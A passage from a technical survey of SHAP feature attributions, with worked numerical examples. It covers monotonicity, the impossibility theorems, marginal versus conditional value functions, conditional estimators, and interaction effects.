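where the other features are the same in both terms. Some come from the house and some from the reference, depending on the order. Now enlarge the house. The second term doesn't change, and the first cannot fall, because the model never falls with area. No step gets smaller, so neither does their average. Averaging over many reference houses preserves the inequality as well, which extends the result to marginal SHAP with any background data.

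With one reference case, the same subtraction determines the sign. If the house is larger than the reference, every step is zero or positive, so the attribution can't be negative, and if the house is smaller, the attribution can't be positive. With a whole background, the sign is certain only if the house is at least as large as every background house or at least as small as every one. For a house in between, the size at which the attribution crosses zero depends on the background and on the house's other features.

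The table shows an example model that predicts house prices from area and location. The background data contain one house for each cell. Each cell gives the predicted price in thousands of euros, followed by the attribution for area in brackets. The baseline is 175.

| Location | 60 m² | 100 m² | 140 m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 100 (−82.5) | 220 (+15) | 250 (+67.5) |
| Country | 100 (−67.5) | 130 (−15) | 250 (+82.5) |

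Predictions rise with area in both rows, and so do the attributions, as the theorem requires. But a house of 100 square metres, the average area in the background, gets +15 in the city and −15 in the country. In the city, most of the gain from a larger house comes before 100 square metres, so the prediction for a house of that size is already above the city average of 190. In the country, most of the gain comes later, so the prediction is still below the country average of 160.

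The guarantee covers one house whose area changes while everything else stays fixed, not comparisons between houses. In the toy model of section one, where each kilometre from the centre lowers the price more for large houses, the house of 140 square metres at 10 kilometres gets +50 for its area. A house of 142 square metres at 15 kilometres gets +42, even though an extra square metre raises the predicted price at both distances.

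Other attribution methods may lack this limited guarantee. Chen repeats an example from the cost-sharing literature, the function x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂) with zero as the reference. With x₂ = 1, raising x₁ from 1 to 3 raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.75. The Shapley value of x₁ rises from 0.25 to 0.375, but its Integrated Gradients attribution falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. Integrated Gradients still has the weaker property that a rising feature above its reference never gets a negative attribution, provided the other features are not below theirs. Conditional SHAP can also violate demand monotonicity when features are correlated.

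### Reading direction from a plot

A single attribution doesn't show the slope, but attributions from many cases often do. They are usually displayed in a summary plot, which has a row for each feature and a dot in that row for each case. The dot's horizontal position is the attribution, and its colour is the feature's value, usually from blue for low to red for high. High values of the feature go with positive attributions if the red dots are on the right and the blue ones on the left, and with negative attributions if the colours are reversed.

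Chen and colleagues use such a plot for a linear model of five-year mortality, based on a US health survey of 25,535 people. The model has a positive coefficient for age and negative ones for relative income, waist circumference and systolic blood pressure. People younger than average therefore have negative attributions in the age row, and older people have positive ones. Someone who looked at only one young person would see a negative value, but the order of the colours along the row shows that the model's predicted risk rises with age.

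For a linear model the colours can't mislead, because the attribution is a straight-line function of the feature. The same reasoning extends to additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature and a constant: f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + c. Adding feature i changes only its own term, so its marginal SHAP value is fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of fᵢ over the background. Plotting the attributions against the feature therefore traces the curve fᵢ, shifted up or down.

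The shift still determines the sign, but the attribution may not be zero at the feature's average. Suppose the curve for area is area²/100 in thousands of euros, and the two background houses have 60 and 140 square metres. The curve's heights there are 36 and 196, which average 116. A house of 100 square metres, the average area, has a height of 100, so its attribution is 100 − 116 = −16. The attribution is zero at about 108 square metres.

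Some features have no single direction of effect. An electricity model may predict high demand on both very cold and very hot days, so the blue and red dots for those days lie together on the right of the plot, and the dots for mild days lie on the left. In *ϕ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) use a squared term to prove that a feature can rank first by average SHAP magnitude even when the straight line that best fits the predictions has a slope of exactly zero for that feature. They propose reporting direction separately. Their method picks the features with the largest average magnitudes, fits a linear regression to the model's predictions (not to the real outcomes), and prints each coefficient beside the SHAP importance, with a measure of how well the regression reproduces the model. A coefficient near zero could mean that a feature has little effect or that it has large effects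 in both directions, and a poor fit is a warning of the second possibility.

The more dangerous plots are the ones that look clear. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, trained several models to predict heart disease from clinical data. They are classifiers, but the SHAP values for their main example explain the model's raw score, which is an ordinary number like a regression prediction. One patient, aged 43, gets −0.22 for age, and in a plot of SHAP values against age a 53-year-old gets about zero. A doctor might draw three conclusions:

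1. Similar patients of a similar age have similar values.
2. This patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53.
3. The model's predicted risk rises with age.

None of these conclusions follows. The first fails badly for a random forest with trees of unlimited depth. Among one patient and the 50 most similar patients, some people of nearly the same age have positive attributions for age and others have negative ones. This scatter is at least visible in the plot.

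The second and third can fail without visible warning. For a model made of 100 small boosted trees, Günther and colleagues again plotted a patient with 50 neighbours, and the values for age rose steadily from the younger to the older patients. But when they varied only that one patient's age in the model's input, the predicted risk fell as age rose.

This can happen because the prediction is the baseline plus all the attributions, and when age changes, the attributions of other features can change too. Among the patients with exercise-induced chest pain, the attribution for that symptom ranged from 0.3 to 0.5, so it must depend on other features, possibly including age. A plot of the attributions for age leaves those changes out, and it compares different patients, who differ in much more than age. The problem arises only if features interact. When the researchers trained an additive model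 on the same data, using trees with a single split, the plot matched the changes in prediction exactly.

They suggest adding those changes to the plot. For the patient and each neighbour, they vary age across the range found in the group, record how the prediction changes, and shift the resulting curve to pass through that person's dot. The highest and lowest of these curves at each age form an envelope. A narrow envelope means the trend in the dots is a fair guide to how the prediction changes with age. For the misleading plot, the envelope was very wide.

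An easier check is to measure how much the dots scatter vertically at a given value of the feature. Günther and colleagues prove that if this variance is at most ε on average for each of d features in some region, an additive model fits the original there with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. The bound is loose, since with ten features it is a hundred times ε. Low scatter in the plot for age alone is not enough, because the condition applies to all the features. The error is also an average over the region, so the additive model can still fit individual patients poorly, which is a reason to prefer the envelope when the decision concerns one person.

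### Can any rule recover the slope from the attributions?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for a wide class of methods and models, no rule for using attributions to infer whether raising a feature raises the prediction is guaranteed to work. This holds even for rules that use the size of an attribution or the pattern across all features, as well as its sign.

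The theorem covers attribution methods that satisfy additivity and linearity, as marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. The class of models must be rich enough to include piecewise linear functions with enough pieces, a condition neural networks easily meet. The analyst sees the attributions for one case and wants to know how the model behaves near it, for instance whether the prediction would rise if a feature rose a little.

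The idea of the proof is that additivity ties an attribution to the model's average over the background, and the background mostly lies far from the case. A house-price model with area as its only feature shows how this works. The house has 100 square metres, and the two background houses have 60 and 140. Here are two models, in thousands of euros, with straight lines between the listed points:

| Model | 60 m² | 90 m² | 100 m² | 110 m² | 140 m² |
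|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising at 100 m² | 120 | 180 | 200 | 220 | 360 |
| Falling at 100 m² | 120 | 220 | 200 | 180 | 360 |

Both models predict 200 for the house and 240 on average for the background, so both give area an attribution of −40. Their slopes at the house are +2 and −2, but no rule based only on the attribution can distinguish them. If the background also included houses near 100 square metres, the two averages might differ, but adjusting the predictions for areas farther from 100 could make them equal again. With several features, the construction adds up one such function per feature, and linearity allows each to be treated separately.

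Suppose a rule outputs "rising" with probability p when the attribution is −40. It is right with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the second, and these add up to 1. A rule's sensitivity is its lowest chance of being right over all models that have the property, and its specificity is its lowest chance of being right over all models that don't. Bilodeau and colleagues show that sensitivity and specificity can never sum to more than 1, which is what tossing a coin without looking at the attributions achieves.

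Counting unknowns makes the result less surprising. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) treats the SHAP values of a case as a system of equations, with one equation per feature and one unknown for each set of features whose average prediction is not yet known. For ten features, that is 10 equations in 1,023 unknowns. The unknowns are averages over large parts of the data, whereas the model's gradient at a case depends only on how the model behaves right next to that case. How much SHAP values reveal therefore depends on how flexible the given kind of function is.

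The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because they have the same slope everywhere. Changing the slope at one house changes it at every house, and the attribution changes too. An analyst who knows the feature's background average can find the slope by division. For example, an attribution of −40 for a house 20 square metres below average means a slope of +2. The theorem does apply to additive models with flexible curves, since the two models in the table are additive. An analyst can recover the curve of such a model by plotting attributions for many cases, but not from a single case.

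The theorem is about the worst case. For any rule, there are models for which it gives wrong answers, but they may be unlike the models people train. A rule could be right for nine out of ten models in ordinary use and still have a worst-case guarantee no better than random guessing. So the theorem doesn't show how often the sign of a SHAP value will mislead an analyst in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues also work out a case with nothing contrived about it, a parabola with one feature:

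f(x) = ax² − x, explained at x = 1

Suppose the background is symmetric around zero, so that x averages 0, and x² averages 0.6. (The proof relies on the average of zero without stating it.) The prediction at x = 1 is a − 1 and the average prediction is 0.6a, so the SHAP value is 0.4a − 1, which is positive when a is above 2.5. The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. For every a between 0.5 and 2.5, the prediction therefore rises with the feature at x = 1 while the feature's SHAP value is negative. If a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, this happens with probability 0.302.

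That percentage depends heavily on the background data. If x² averages 4 instead of 0.6, the SHAP value becomes −3a − 1, and its sign disagrees with the slope's whenever a is above 0.5 or below −1/3. This happens in about 68% of the models, so an analyst would be right more often by reading every sign in reverse. Neither percentage is an estimate for real regression models, but the example shows that a smooth, simple curve is enough to produce the disagreement, and that changing only the background data can make the same reading rule go from mostly right to mostly wrong.

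Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used 20 examples to test how well the attributions predicted the networks' local behaviour. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than random guessing, so the methods can fail on ordinary trained models as well as on models built to defeat them. But only one of the eight datasets, abalone, is a regression task, in which the model estimates a shellfish's age from its measurements. All the models were neural networks, so the experiments are little evidence of how often the signs would mislead for boosted trees.

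*InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that this kind of test is ill-posed because a SHAP value measures the height of a function, not its slope, and so shouldn't be compared with a gradient. Someone who wants the slope can differentiate the SHAP value, or the curve of an additive model, with respect to the feature. The linear formula supports this view, since wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) is a height above an average and its derivative is wᵢ. The objection is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help people who already read a plus as "more would raise the prediction". The theorem gives them a good reason to stop reading it that way.

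### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can answer the slope question more simply by changing the feature, holding the others fixed, and comparing the two predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough direct queries of this kind can settle questions about local behaviour that attributions cannot. More broadly, they advise stating the question first, because a precise question often shows what to test.

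The test also takes little compute. Raising each of 20 features once requires 21 predictions, including the original one, far fewer than sampling-based SHAP usually needs. For neural networks and other smooth models, the gradient gives all the slopes at a point in one calculation, though it describes only very small changes. For tree ensembles, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a small change may not cross any split, so the analyst has to choose a step large enough to cross one.

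How a prediction changes can depend on how much the feature changes. In the two models that share an attribution of −40, enlarging the house from 100 to 110 square metres raises the prediction by 20 thousand euros in one and lowers it by 20 thousand in the other, but enlarging it to 140 square metres raises the prediction by 160 thousand in both. Someone planning a small extension therefore needs to query the model at a different size from someone planning a large one. Predictions at several sizes in between would show where the second model's prediction stops falling and starts to rise.

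## How do correlated features change the values?

In section two, the area of a small house near the city centre had a value of −6 thousand euros under marginal SHAP and +12 thousand under conditional SHAP. Both were exact values for the same prediction. The values differed because size and location were correlated in the ten training houses, and the two methods treat correlation differently.

### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

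Let x be the case to explain, S the set of known features, and X a case drawn at random from the population. The two value functions are

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

where E stands for an average, x_S for the case's own values of the known features, and X_rest for random values of the others. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, illustrates the difference with a table of data. The marginal calculation keeps every row and overwrites the known columns with the values of the case. The conditional calculation keeps only the rows that already have those values, and changes nothing in them. Many papers call the first version interventional and the second observational.

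Both functions return the average prediction when no features are known and f(x) when all of them are. Marginal and conditional SHAP values therefore have the same sum, f(x) minus the average prediction, and can differ only in how they divide it among the features.

If the features are independent, knowing some of them tells you nothing about the rest, so X_rest has the same distribution among the rows that match the known values as among all rows. The value function is then the same whichever set of rows is used to compute it, and so are the attributions. If the features are correlated, learning one value shifts the likely values of the others. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) traces how this shift affects the SHAP values.

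### A linear model with two correlated features

The smallest useful example is a linear model f(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ whose two features are standard normal (bell-shaped, with average 0 and standard deviation 1) and have correlation r. For such features, the expected value of feature 2 given feature 1 is r × x₁, and the expected value of feature 1 given feature 2 is r × x₂. That is all the conditional calculation needs:

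| Known | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | b₀ | b₀ |
| Feature 1 | b₀ + b₁x₁ | b₀ + b₁x₁ + r b₂x₁ |
| Feature 2 | b₀ + b₂x₂ | b₀ + b₂x₂ + r b₁x₂ |
| Both | b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ | b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ |

Under conditional SHAP, feature 1 adds b₁x₁ + r b₂x₁ when it arrives first. When it arrives second, it adds only b₁x₁ − r b₁x₂, because feature 2 has already given part of its value away. The average of the two steps is

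φ₁ = b₁x₁ + (r/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂)

and in the same way

φ₂ = b₂x₂ + (r/2)(b₁x₂ − b₂x₁)

The terms with r cancel when the two are added, as they must. Marginal SHAP gives b₁x₁ and b₂x₂ for every r.

Now let feature 1 be a house's floor area and feature 2 its number of rooms, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose the model is f = 2x₁ − x₂, with the price in tens of thousands of euros above the average. The minus sign is plausible, since more rooms in the same floor area means smaller rooms. Large houses usually have more rooms, so let r be 0.8. For a house one standard deviation above average in both, the prediction is 1, and the two methods divide it like this:

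| | Area | Rooms | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

Marginal SHAP gives the rooms −1 because the model subtracts 1 for them. Conditional SHAP gives them +0.2, which is the average of two changes in the expected price. Learning that the house has many rooms raises the expected price by 0.6 if nothing else is known, because the house is then likely to be large, but lowers it by 0.2 if the area is already known. For this house, the conditional value of the rooms is −1 + 1.5r, where r is the correlation between rooms and area, so it becomes positive when r exceeds two thirds, even though the model hasn't changed.

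When b₂ is zero, the model f = 2x₁ does not use the number of rooms, but rooms still get a conditional value of (r/2)b₁x₂ = 0.8, and area gets the remaining 1.2. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a more extreme example, in which two features are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model returns the first. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above the average. Marginal SHAP gives all 0.5 to the first feature, while conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each.

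Janzing and colleagues explain that conditional SHAP can credit an unused feature without violating the dummy axiom from section one, because that axiom applies to the value function. Learning the second feature changes the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1, so the feature isn't a dummy in the value function, even though the model doesn't use it. Sundararajan and Najmi proposed a dummy axiom for the model itself, under which a feature that never changes the prediction must get zero. Marginal SHAP satisfies this stricter axiom, but conditional SHAP does not.

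### Inputs that cannot occur

Marginal SHAP gets that property by running the model on inputs that mix feature values from the explained case with values from other cases. When features are correlated, some of these mixtures are off-distribution inputs, combinations that real data would rarely or never contain. Rozenfeld mentions a model whose features include a person's age and whether they have a driving licence. The marginal calculation can run that model on a child with a licence.

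A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model predicts yearly spending on travel, and the background data are four people:

| Person | Number in background | Prediction (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Child without licence | 2 | 200 |
| Adult without licence | 1 | 600 |
| Adult with licence | 1 | 1,000 |
| Child with licence | 0 | c |

The baseline is 500, and the prediction for the adult with a licence is 500 above it. To find the marginal value of knowing only the licence, the program gives all four people a licence, including the two children, and averages the predictions. Half of that average depends on c, the prediction for a child with a licence, which training did nothing to make accurate.

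If c is 400, being an adult and having a licence each get +250. If c is 2,000, being an adult gets −150 and having a licence gets +650. The two models make the same predictions for everyone who exists, and the sign for age differs only because of how they extrapolate to eight-year-old drivers. Conditional SHAP uses only combinations of features that actually occur, so it gives +150 for age and +350 for the licence in both cases.

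Analysts often create this problem by adding calculated features. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. To value the first two alone, marginal SHAP draws the third from other rows, so the third value almost never equals the product. They also describe how Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate illegally on real inputs but behave differently on the mixtures that KernelSHAP generates, which made the explanations look fair.

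Conditional SHAP resists this attack if its estimates are good, because two models that agree on every input that occurs have the same conditional values. For the same reason, it can't distinguish models that differ only on inputs that never occur. In the example of the two identical binary features, the models f = x₁, f = x₂ and f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ make the same predictions on real data. When both features are 1, conditional SHAP gives each feature +0.25 in all three models. Marginal SHAP gives different values for each model, with +1.5 and −1 for the last. A programmer who wants to know which column the model uses needs the marginal values.

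### The arguments for each side

Janzing and colleagues make the case for marginal SHAP by separating the features of a real object from the numbers that go into the algorithm. A real house can't easily gain floor area without gaining rooms, but anyone can type a new area into the computer and leave the rooms alone. If the question is why the algorithm produced its output, they argue, only the second kind of change matters. Lundberg and Lee had presented the marginal average as a convenient approximation to the conditional one. Janzing's group consider it the right quantity in its own right, and they warn other researchers against "improving" SHAP with better conditional estimates. (Their argument is a causal one, about the program and not about houses.)

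Aas, Jullum and Løland were among the researchers they had in mind. These three developed better conditional estimates because they thought an explanation should respect the dependence among features. Frye and colleagues agreed, objecting that marginal SHAP evaluates models on impossible data points. Olsen, Glad and colleagues, including Aas and Jullum, write in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) that assuming features are independent can give incorrect explanations of real data.

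Calling the marginal values "incorrect" assumes that the conditional values are the target. The marginal estimate for the rooms differs from conditional SHAP by 1.2, but it describes the formula 2x₁ − x₂ without error. Similarly, the objection to crediting features that the model ignores assumes that the attribution should describe the formula. If it should instead describe what an observer can learn about the prediction from a feature, giving these features zero would be a mistake.

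The objection about impossible inputs is harder to answer that way, because a user of marginal SHAP wants to understand how the model behaves on real cases, and the values also reflect its behaviour on other inputs. Rozenfeld, who favours the marginal version, replies that this is a practical problem caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate badly, and that analysts can often reduce it. That is convincing for rare combinations but less so for the child with a licence, since no amount of extra data will include one. Rozenfeld also objects that conditional SHAP treats correlation as causation, which is a serious objection only when people read the values causally rather than as statements about information.

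Kumar and colleagues conclude that both the marginal and conditional versions are defective, and call the choice between them a catch-22. They object that the marginal version evaluates the model on off-distribution inputs, while the conditional version gives values that depend on which features the analyst includes in the explanation, even among features that carry identical information.

In the ten-house example from section two, conditional SHAP gave the small house near the centre +12 for area and +36 for distance. Adding a column with the distance in miles next to the one in kilometres adds no information and leaves the predictions unchanged. But with three features, at least one of the distances comes before area in two thirds of the orders instead of half. Area falls to +6.7, and the two distances get +20.7 each, or 41.3 together. Kumar's group imagine that one of the two columns is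 a sensitive attribute and the other a harmless-looking proxy for it. Two fairness audits of effectively the same model would then report different numbers, depending on whether the auditor listed both columns. Marginal SHAP doesn't have this problem as long as the model ignores the extra column, which then gets zero and doesn't change the other values.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues recommend marginal SHAP for understanding a particular model and conditional SHAP when the model is only a means of studying patterns in the data. Their later survey adds that many other explanation methods face the same conflict between these two aims. Linear regression has a version of it too, since different sets of coefficients can be equally accurate when predictors are correlated.

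Choosing the value function by purpose is the most defensible of these positions, because the two functions suit different questions and each side draws its best examples from its own question. But an analyst with a good reason to use marginal SHAP still has to worry about the impossible inputs, and one who uses conditional SHAP still has to decide which columns to include.

### Three experiments on choosing by purpose

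The earlier of the two Chen papers supports its recommendation with three examples, all using linear or logistic models. In one, the researchers explained the predictions of the mortality model from section three using its four features plus body mass index, which the model does not use. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index no credit, while conditional SHAP gave it a noticeable share and reduced the shares of the other four. Chen and colleagues suggest this could help detect hidden bias, since a lender might remove a protected attribute from a model and still rely on features correlated with it. They concede that simpler tools, such as a table of correlations, can find the same correlated features.

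The second example uses a logistic regression that predicted whether borrowers on LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, would default. The researchers asked which explanation would be more useful to someone who had been refused a loan. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then set them to their averages one at a time, starting from the top, for up to ten features. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking.

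That outcome was close to guaranteed. In a model that is linear in the log-odds, replacing a feature with its average lowers the log-odds by exactly wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the feature's marginal SHAP value. Ranking features by this value therefore puts the largest reductions first, and no other ranking can lower the log-odds more after any number of replacements. The example illustrates well what marginal SHAP measures, but it would have been an informative test only with a nonlinear model. It also isn't much of a guide to applicants' real prospects, because few people can set their income to the average and hold everything else fixed.

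The third example is the gene study from section one, which aimed to find the 40 genes behind a simulated drug response rather than explain a model. The gene measurements were real and came from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The researchers fitted a Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and compared the marginal and conditional rankings of the genes. Both rankings found more of the 40 genes than chance would, and the conditional ranking found more than the marginal one at every position in the list.

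The gap arises because the Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and the one it keeps may not be among the 40. Marginal SHAP gives the dropped genes values of zero, whereas conditional SHAP gives them some of the credit. Conditional SHAP does this for every gene correlated with the kept one, including those with no effect on the drug response, so it adds candidates without identifying the right gene.

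When the researchers replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, whose penalty encourages correlated features to share the weight, marginal SHAP also recovered more of the true genes. This worked about as well as the conditional calculation, which took six hours to prepare on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. For linear models, this is a strong practical argument for handling correlation when fitting the model instead of when explaining it. Whether the argument applies to other kinds of model is an open question.

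### Estimating the conditional values

Conditional SHAP requires the expected prediction for every set of known features, which can rarely be calculated directly from the data. Averaging the predictions for matching rows works for a few yes-or-no features but soon fails with continuous ones. As Chen and colleagues note in their survey, hardly anyone is exactly 5.879 feet tall, so the average may include only the person whose prediction is being explained. Olsen and colleagues compare several methods developed to get around this problem.

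The *empirical* method uses similar rows instead of identical ones and gives more weight to closer matches. If it treats every row as equally similar, it becomes marginal SHAP.

The *Gaussian* method assumes that all the features together follow a multivariate normal distribution. It estimates their averages μ and covariances Σ from the data, and the expected values of the missing features then follow from a formula,

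μ_rest + Σ_rest,S × (Σ_S,S)⁻¹ × (x_S − μ_S)

which reduces to r × x₁ in the two-feature example. The method draws missing values from the normal distribution around this centre and averages the model's predictions. A *copula* version first converts each feature to a normal scale by its ranks, and converts the draws back afterwards, so it can handle skewed features.

Tree-based estimation makes no such assumption. For each set of known features, a program called ctree grows a decision tree that predicts the missing features from the known ones. It then samples training rows from the leaf that the explained case falls into. The neural method, VAEAC, trains a single network to fill in masked values and uses it for every set of known features.

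Regression can estimate v(S) without generating values for the missing features. The conditional expectation is the best guess at f(X) by squared error given only the features in S, so regressing the model's own predictions on those features estimates v(S) directly. The analyst can fit a separate regression for each set, or a single one for all sets with extra columns that mark which features are missing. The single regression needs every training row once for each set, so 1,000 rows grow to 254,000 with eight features and to more than 65 million with sixteen.

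To check accuracy, Olsen's team simulated eight normally distributed features, for which they could compute the true conditional values. The Gaussian and copula methods were usually the most accurate, as expected, since their assumption was true. With a skewed distribution, the Gaussian method lost this advantage. Sampling features as if they were independent worked well at zero correlation but was often the worst method at high correlation. It did relatively better with only 100 training rows, because the other methods then had too little data to learn the dependence.

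The true conditional values are unknown for real data, so the comparisons there use the mean squared difference between the model's full prediction and the estimated v(S), taken over all feature sets and test cases. Lower is better, but even perfect estimates would not reach zero, because the missing features affect the prediction. The score can therefore rank methods, but it doesn't show how close any of their estimates are to the true values.

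Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, repeated the comparison with TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN takes a whole training table as input and predicts new rows without further training, so it can serve as a separate regression for each set of features with little computation. The table shows scores for three regression tasks: the age of abalone, the progression of diabetes and the quality of red wine. The explained models are a smooth nonlinear regression, a linear model built on principal components, and a random forest.

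| Method | Abalone | Diabetes | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring dependence | 8.68 | 0.196 | 0.145 |
| Empirical | 1.54 | 0.143 | 0.088 |
| Gaussian | 1.35 | 0.127 | 0.118 |
| Copula | 1.22 | 0.127 | 0.107 |
| Ctree | 1.39 | 0.158 | 0.102 |
| VAEAC | 1.18 | 0.128 | 0.093 |
| Separate random forests | 1.24 | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| Separate TabPFN (version 2) | 1.14 | 0.125 | 0.144 |

Correlation between features explains much of the difference in how the methods perform. The abalone measurements have an average correlation of 0.89, and ignoring it gives very poor results, while the other methods differ little by comparison. In the wine data, the average correlation is only 0.20, and the choice of estimator matters more. The regression methods do best when they resemble the model being explained, which is why random forest regressions do best at explaining the random forest fitted to the wine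 data.

In the wine column, TabPFN's score is practically the same as the score from ignoring dependence, and its best variant reached only 0.129. This contradicts Olsen and Christensen's description of TabPFN as only marginally worse than the best method where it doesn't win. TabPFN does have an advantage on smooth models, mostly in speed. For the abalone data with the animals' sex included, it scored slightly better than VAEAC and took about 4 minutes instead of 12 hours, though it ran on a graphics card rather than an ordinary processor. On a larger census dataset with 14 features, the most accurate method took 35 days and TabPFN took about three.

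These scores measure closeness to the conditional SHAP values, so a method that estimates marginal values will necessarily score worse. They therefore can't show whether conditional SHAP is the better choice. They do show that conditional attributions also depend on a second model, which describes how the features are related, and that errors in this model can change the attributions as much as the explained model does.

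### What current software computes

Most users get marginal SHAP without choosing it. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), it is still the default in recent releases of TreeSHAP, and KernelSHAP also estimates it.

The shapr package computes conditional values and includes most of the estimators above. The xplainfi package offers both marginal and conditional versions of SAGE, which applies Shapley's formula to importance over a whole dataset. Neither package provides confidence intervals with proven coverage for its conditional importances.

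### Correlation-aware sampling and grouped features

In *Corr-SHAP*, El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the computation that conditional estimates require. They model the features as multivariate normal and sample fewer sets whose members are highly correlated, on the grounds that such sets are redundant. They then reweight the sample to undo the resulting bias. This sampling scheme affects only the speed and noise of the estimates. The quantity being estimated depends on how the method fills in missing features, by default with their conditional averages.

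For a nonlinear model, that shortcut does not give conditional SHAP. Suppose the model is f = x₂², the correlation is 0.8 and the only known value is x₁ = 1. The shortcut squares the conditional average of x₂, which is 0.8, and gets 0.64. The conditional average of x₂² is 1, because x₂ still varies around 0.8. Corr-SHAP can sample missing values instead, which avoids this error but takes more computation.

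The evidence for Corr-SHAP is thin so far. El Hamdi and colleagues tested it on four classification tasks and did not compare it with exact conditional values. In one test, four features were nearly identical, and the outcome depended only on the first. Corr-SHAP spread the credit evenly over all four, while the other methods concentrated it on the first or second. The researchers count the even spread as a success and call the concentration a "collapse". Someone who wanted to know which of the four features the classifier used would prefer the concentrated credit.

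Grouping treats correlated features as one, which avoids having to divide credit between them. Area and rooms, for example, enter and leave together and get a single attribution. In the example with f = 2x₁ − x₂, the pair gets +1 under both versions of SHAP, which differ only in how they divide that 1 between the two features. For any model, each group's value is the same under marginal and conditional SHAP if the groups are independent of each other. Under that condition, combining one house's area and rooms with another house's location also produces no impossible inputs. In the example with kilometres and miles, treating the two columns as one feature restores the original +12 and +36.

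Groups are seldom fully independent, so the analyst has to choose how correlated features must be to share a group. A high threshold leaves correlated features in different groups, and a low one may put nearly every feature into a single group whose value is just the prediction minus the baseline. A group's value also combines the effects of its features, so an attribution of +1 for size doesn't show that the model adds for area and subtracts for rooms. To see that, the analyst can change only area or only rooms in the model's input, as in section three, preferably by no more than real houses of similar size differ.

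## What happens when features interact?

Even when features are independent, a SHAP value can be hard to interpret if they interact, meaning that the effect of changing one depends on the value of another. In the toy model of section one, an extra kilometre from the centre lowers the predicted price by €1,000 for a house of 90 square metres and by €6,000 for one of 140. For smooth models, *SAILS* (2026) tests for interaction by differentiating the prediction with respect to one feature and then the other, squaring the result, and averaging it over the data. The two features interact if that average is above zero.

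Marginal and conditional SHAP agree when the features are independent, so that is the easiest setting in which to see what interactions do.

### One term for each set of features

The functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) rewrites a model as a sum with one term for every set of features:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…ₙ(x)

Wassily Hoeffding introduced the functional ANOVA decomposition in 1948 for independent features. The constant f₀ is the average prediction. The term for feature i is the average prediction with only that feature known, minus f₀. The term for a pair is the average prediction with both features known, minus f₀ and the two single terms. Larger sets work the same way, so n features give 2ⁿ terms, many of which may be zero.

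For the toy model and its four background houses, the result is

price = 200 + 1.5 × (area − 100) − 2 × (distance − 5) − 0.1 × (area − 100) × (distance − 5)

Multiplying this out gives back the original formula, in which distance has a coefficient of +8. That is the effect of an extra kilometre on a house with no floor area. The −2 is more useful because it is the effect on a house of average size. There are many other ways to write the same function, but only this one has terms that average to zero over each of their features.

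For the house of 140 square metres at 10 kilometres, the terms are the three pieces from section one: +60 for area, −10 for distance and −20 for the two together, which they share equally. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, work this out for three independent features:

φ₁ = f₁ + ½(f₁₂ + f₁₃) + ⅓f₁₂₃

In general, a feature's attribution is its own term plus an equal share of every interaction it is part of. The shares are equal because an interaction term enters the value function only when the last of its features is added, and each of them is added last equally often across all possible orders.

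### When the terms cancel

Suppose two independent features, x₁ and x₂, both average zero, and the model is f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the prediction is −1 and the baseline is 0.

| | Own term | Half of joint term | SHAP value | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | +2 |

Feature 1 gets a SHAP value of zero, although the prediction falls by 1 for each unit that feature 1 rises. The same happens in every case with x₂ = −1, because the SHAP value of feature 1 is x₁(1 + x₂). The prediction in these cases is −x₁, so all the differences between their predictions come from feature 1. But SHAP attributes the whole prediction to feature 2, which has the same value in all of them, and a plot of feature 1's SHAP values for this group would be a flat line at zero.

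Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, give a higher-stakes example in which an algorithm admits applicants if g + d − 2gd is above zero. Here g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the department. If both features average zero, a woman applying to the department with d = 1 scores 0 and is rejected. Her SHAP value for gender is 0, even though a man applying to the same department would score 2 and be admitted.

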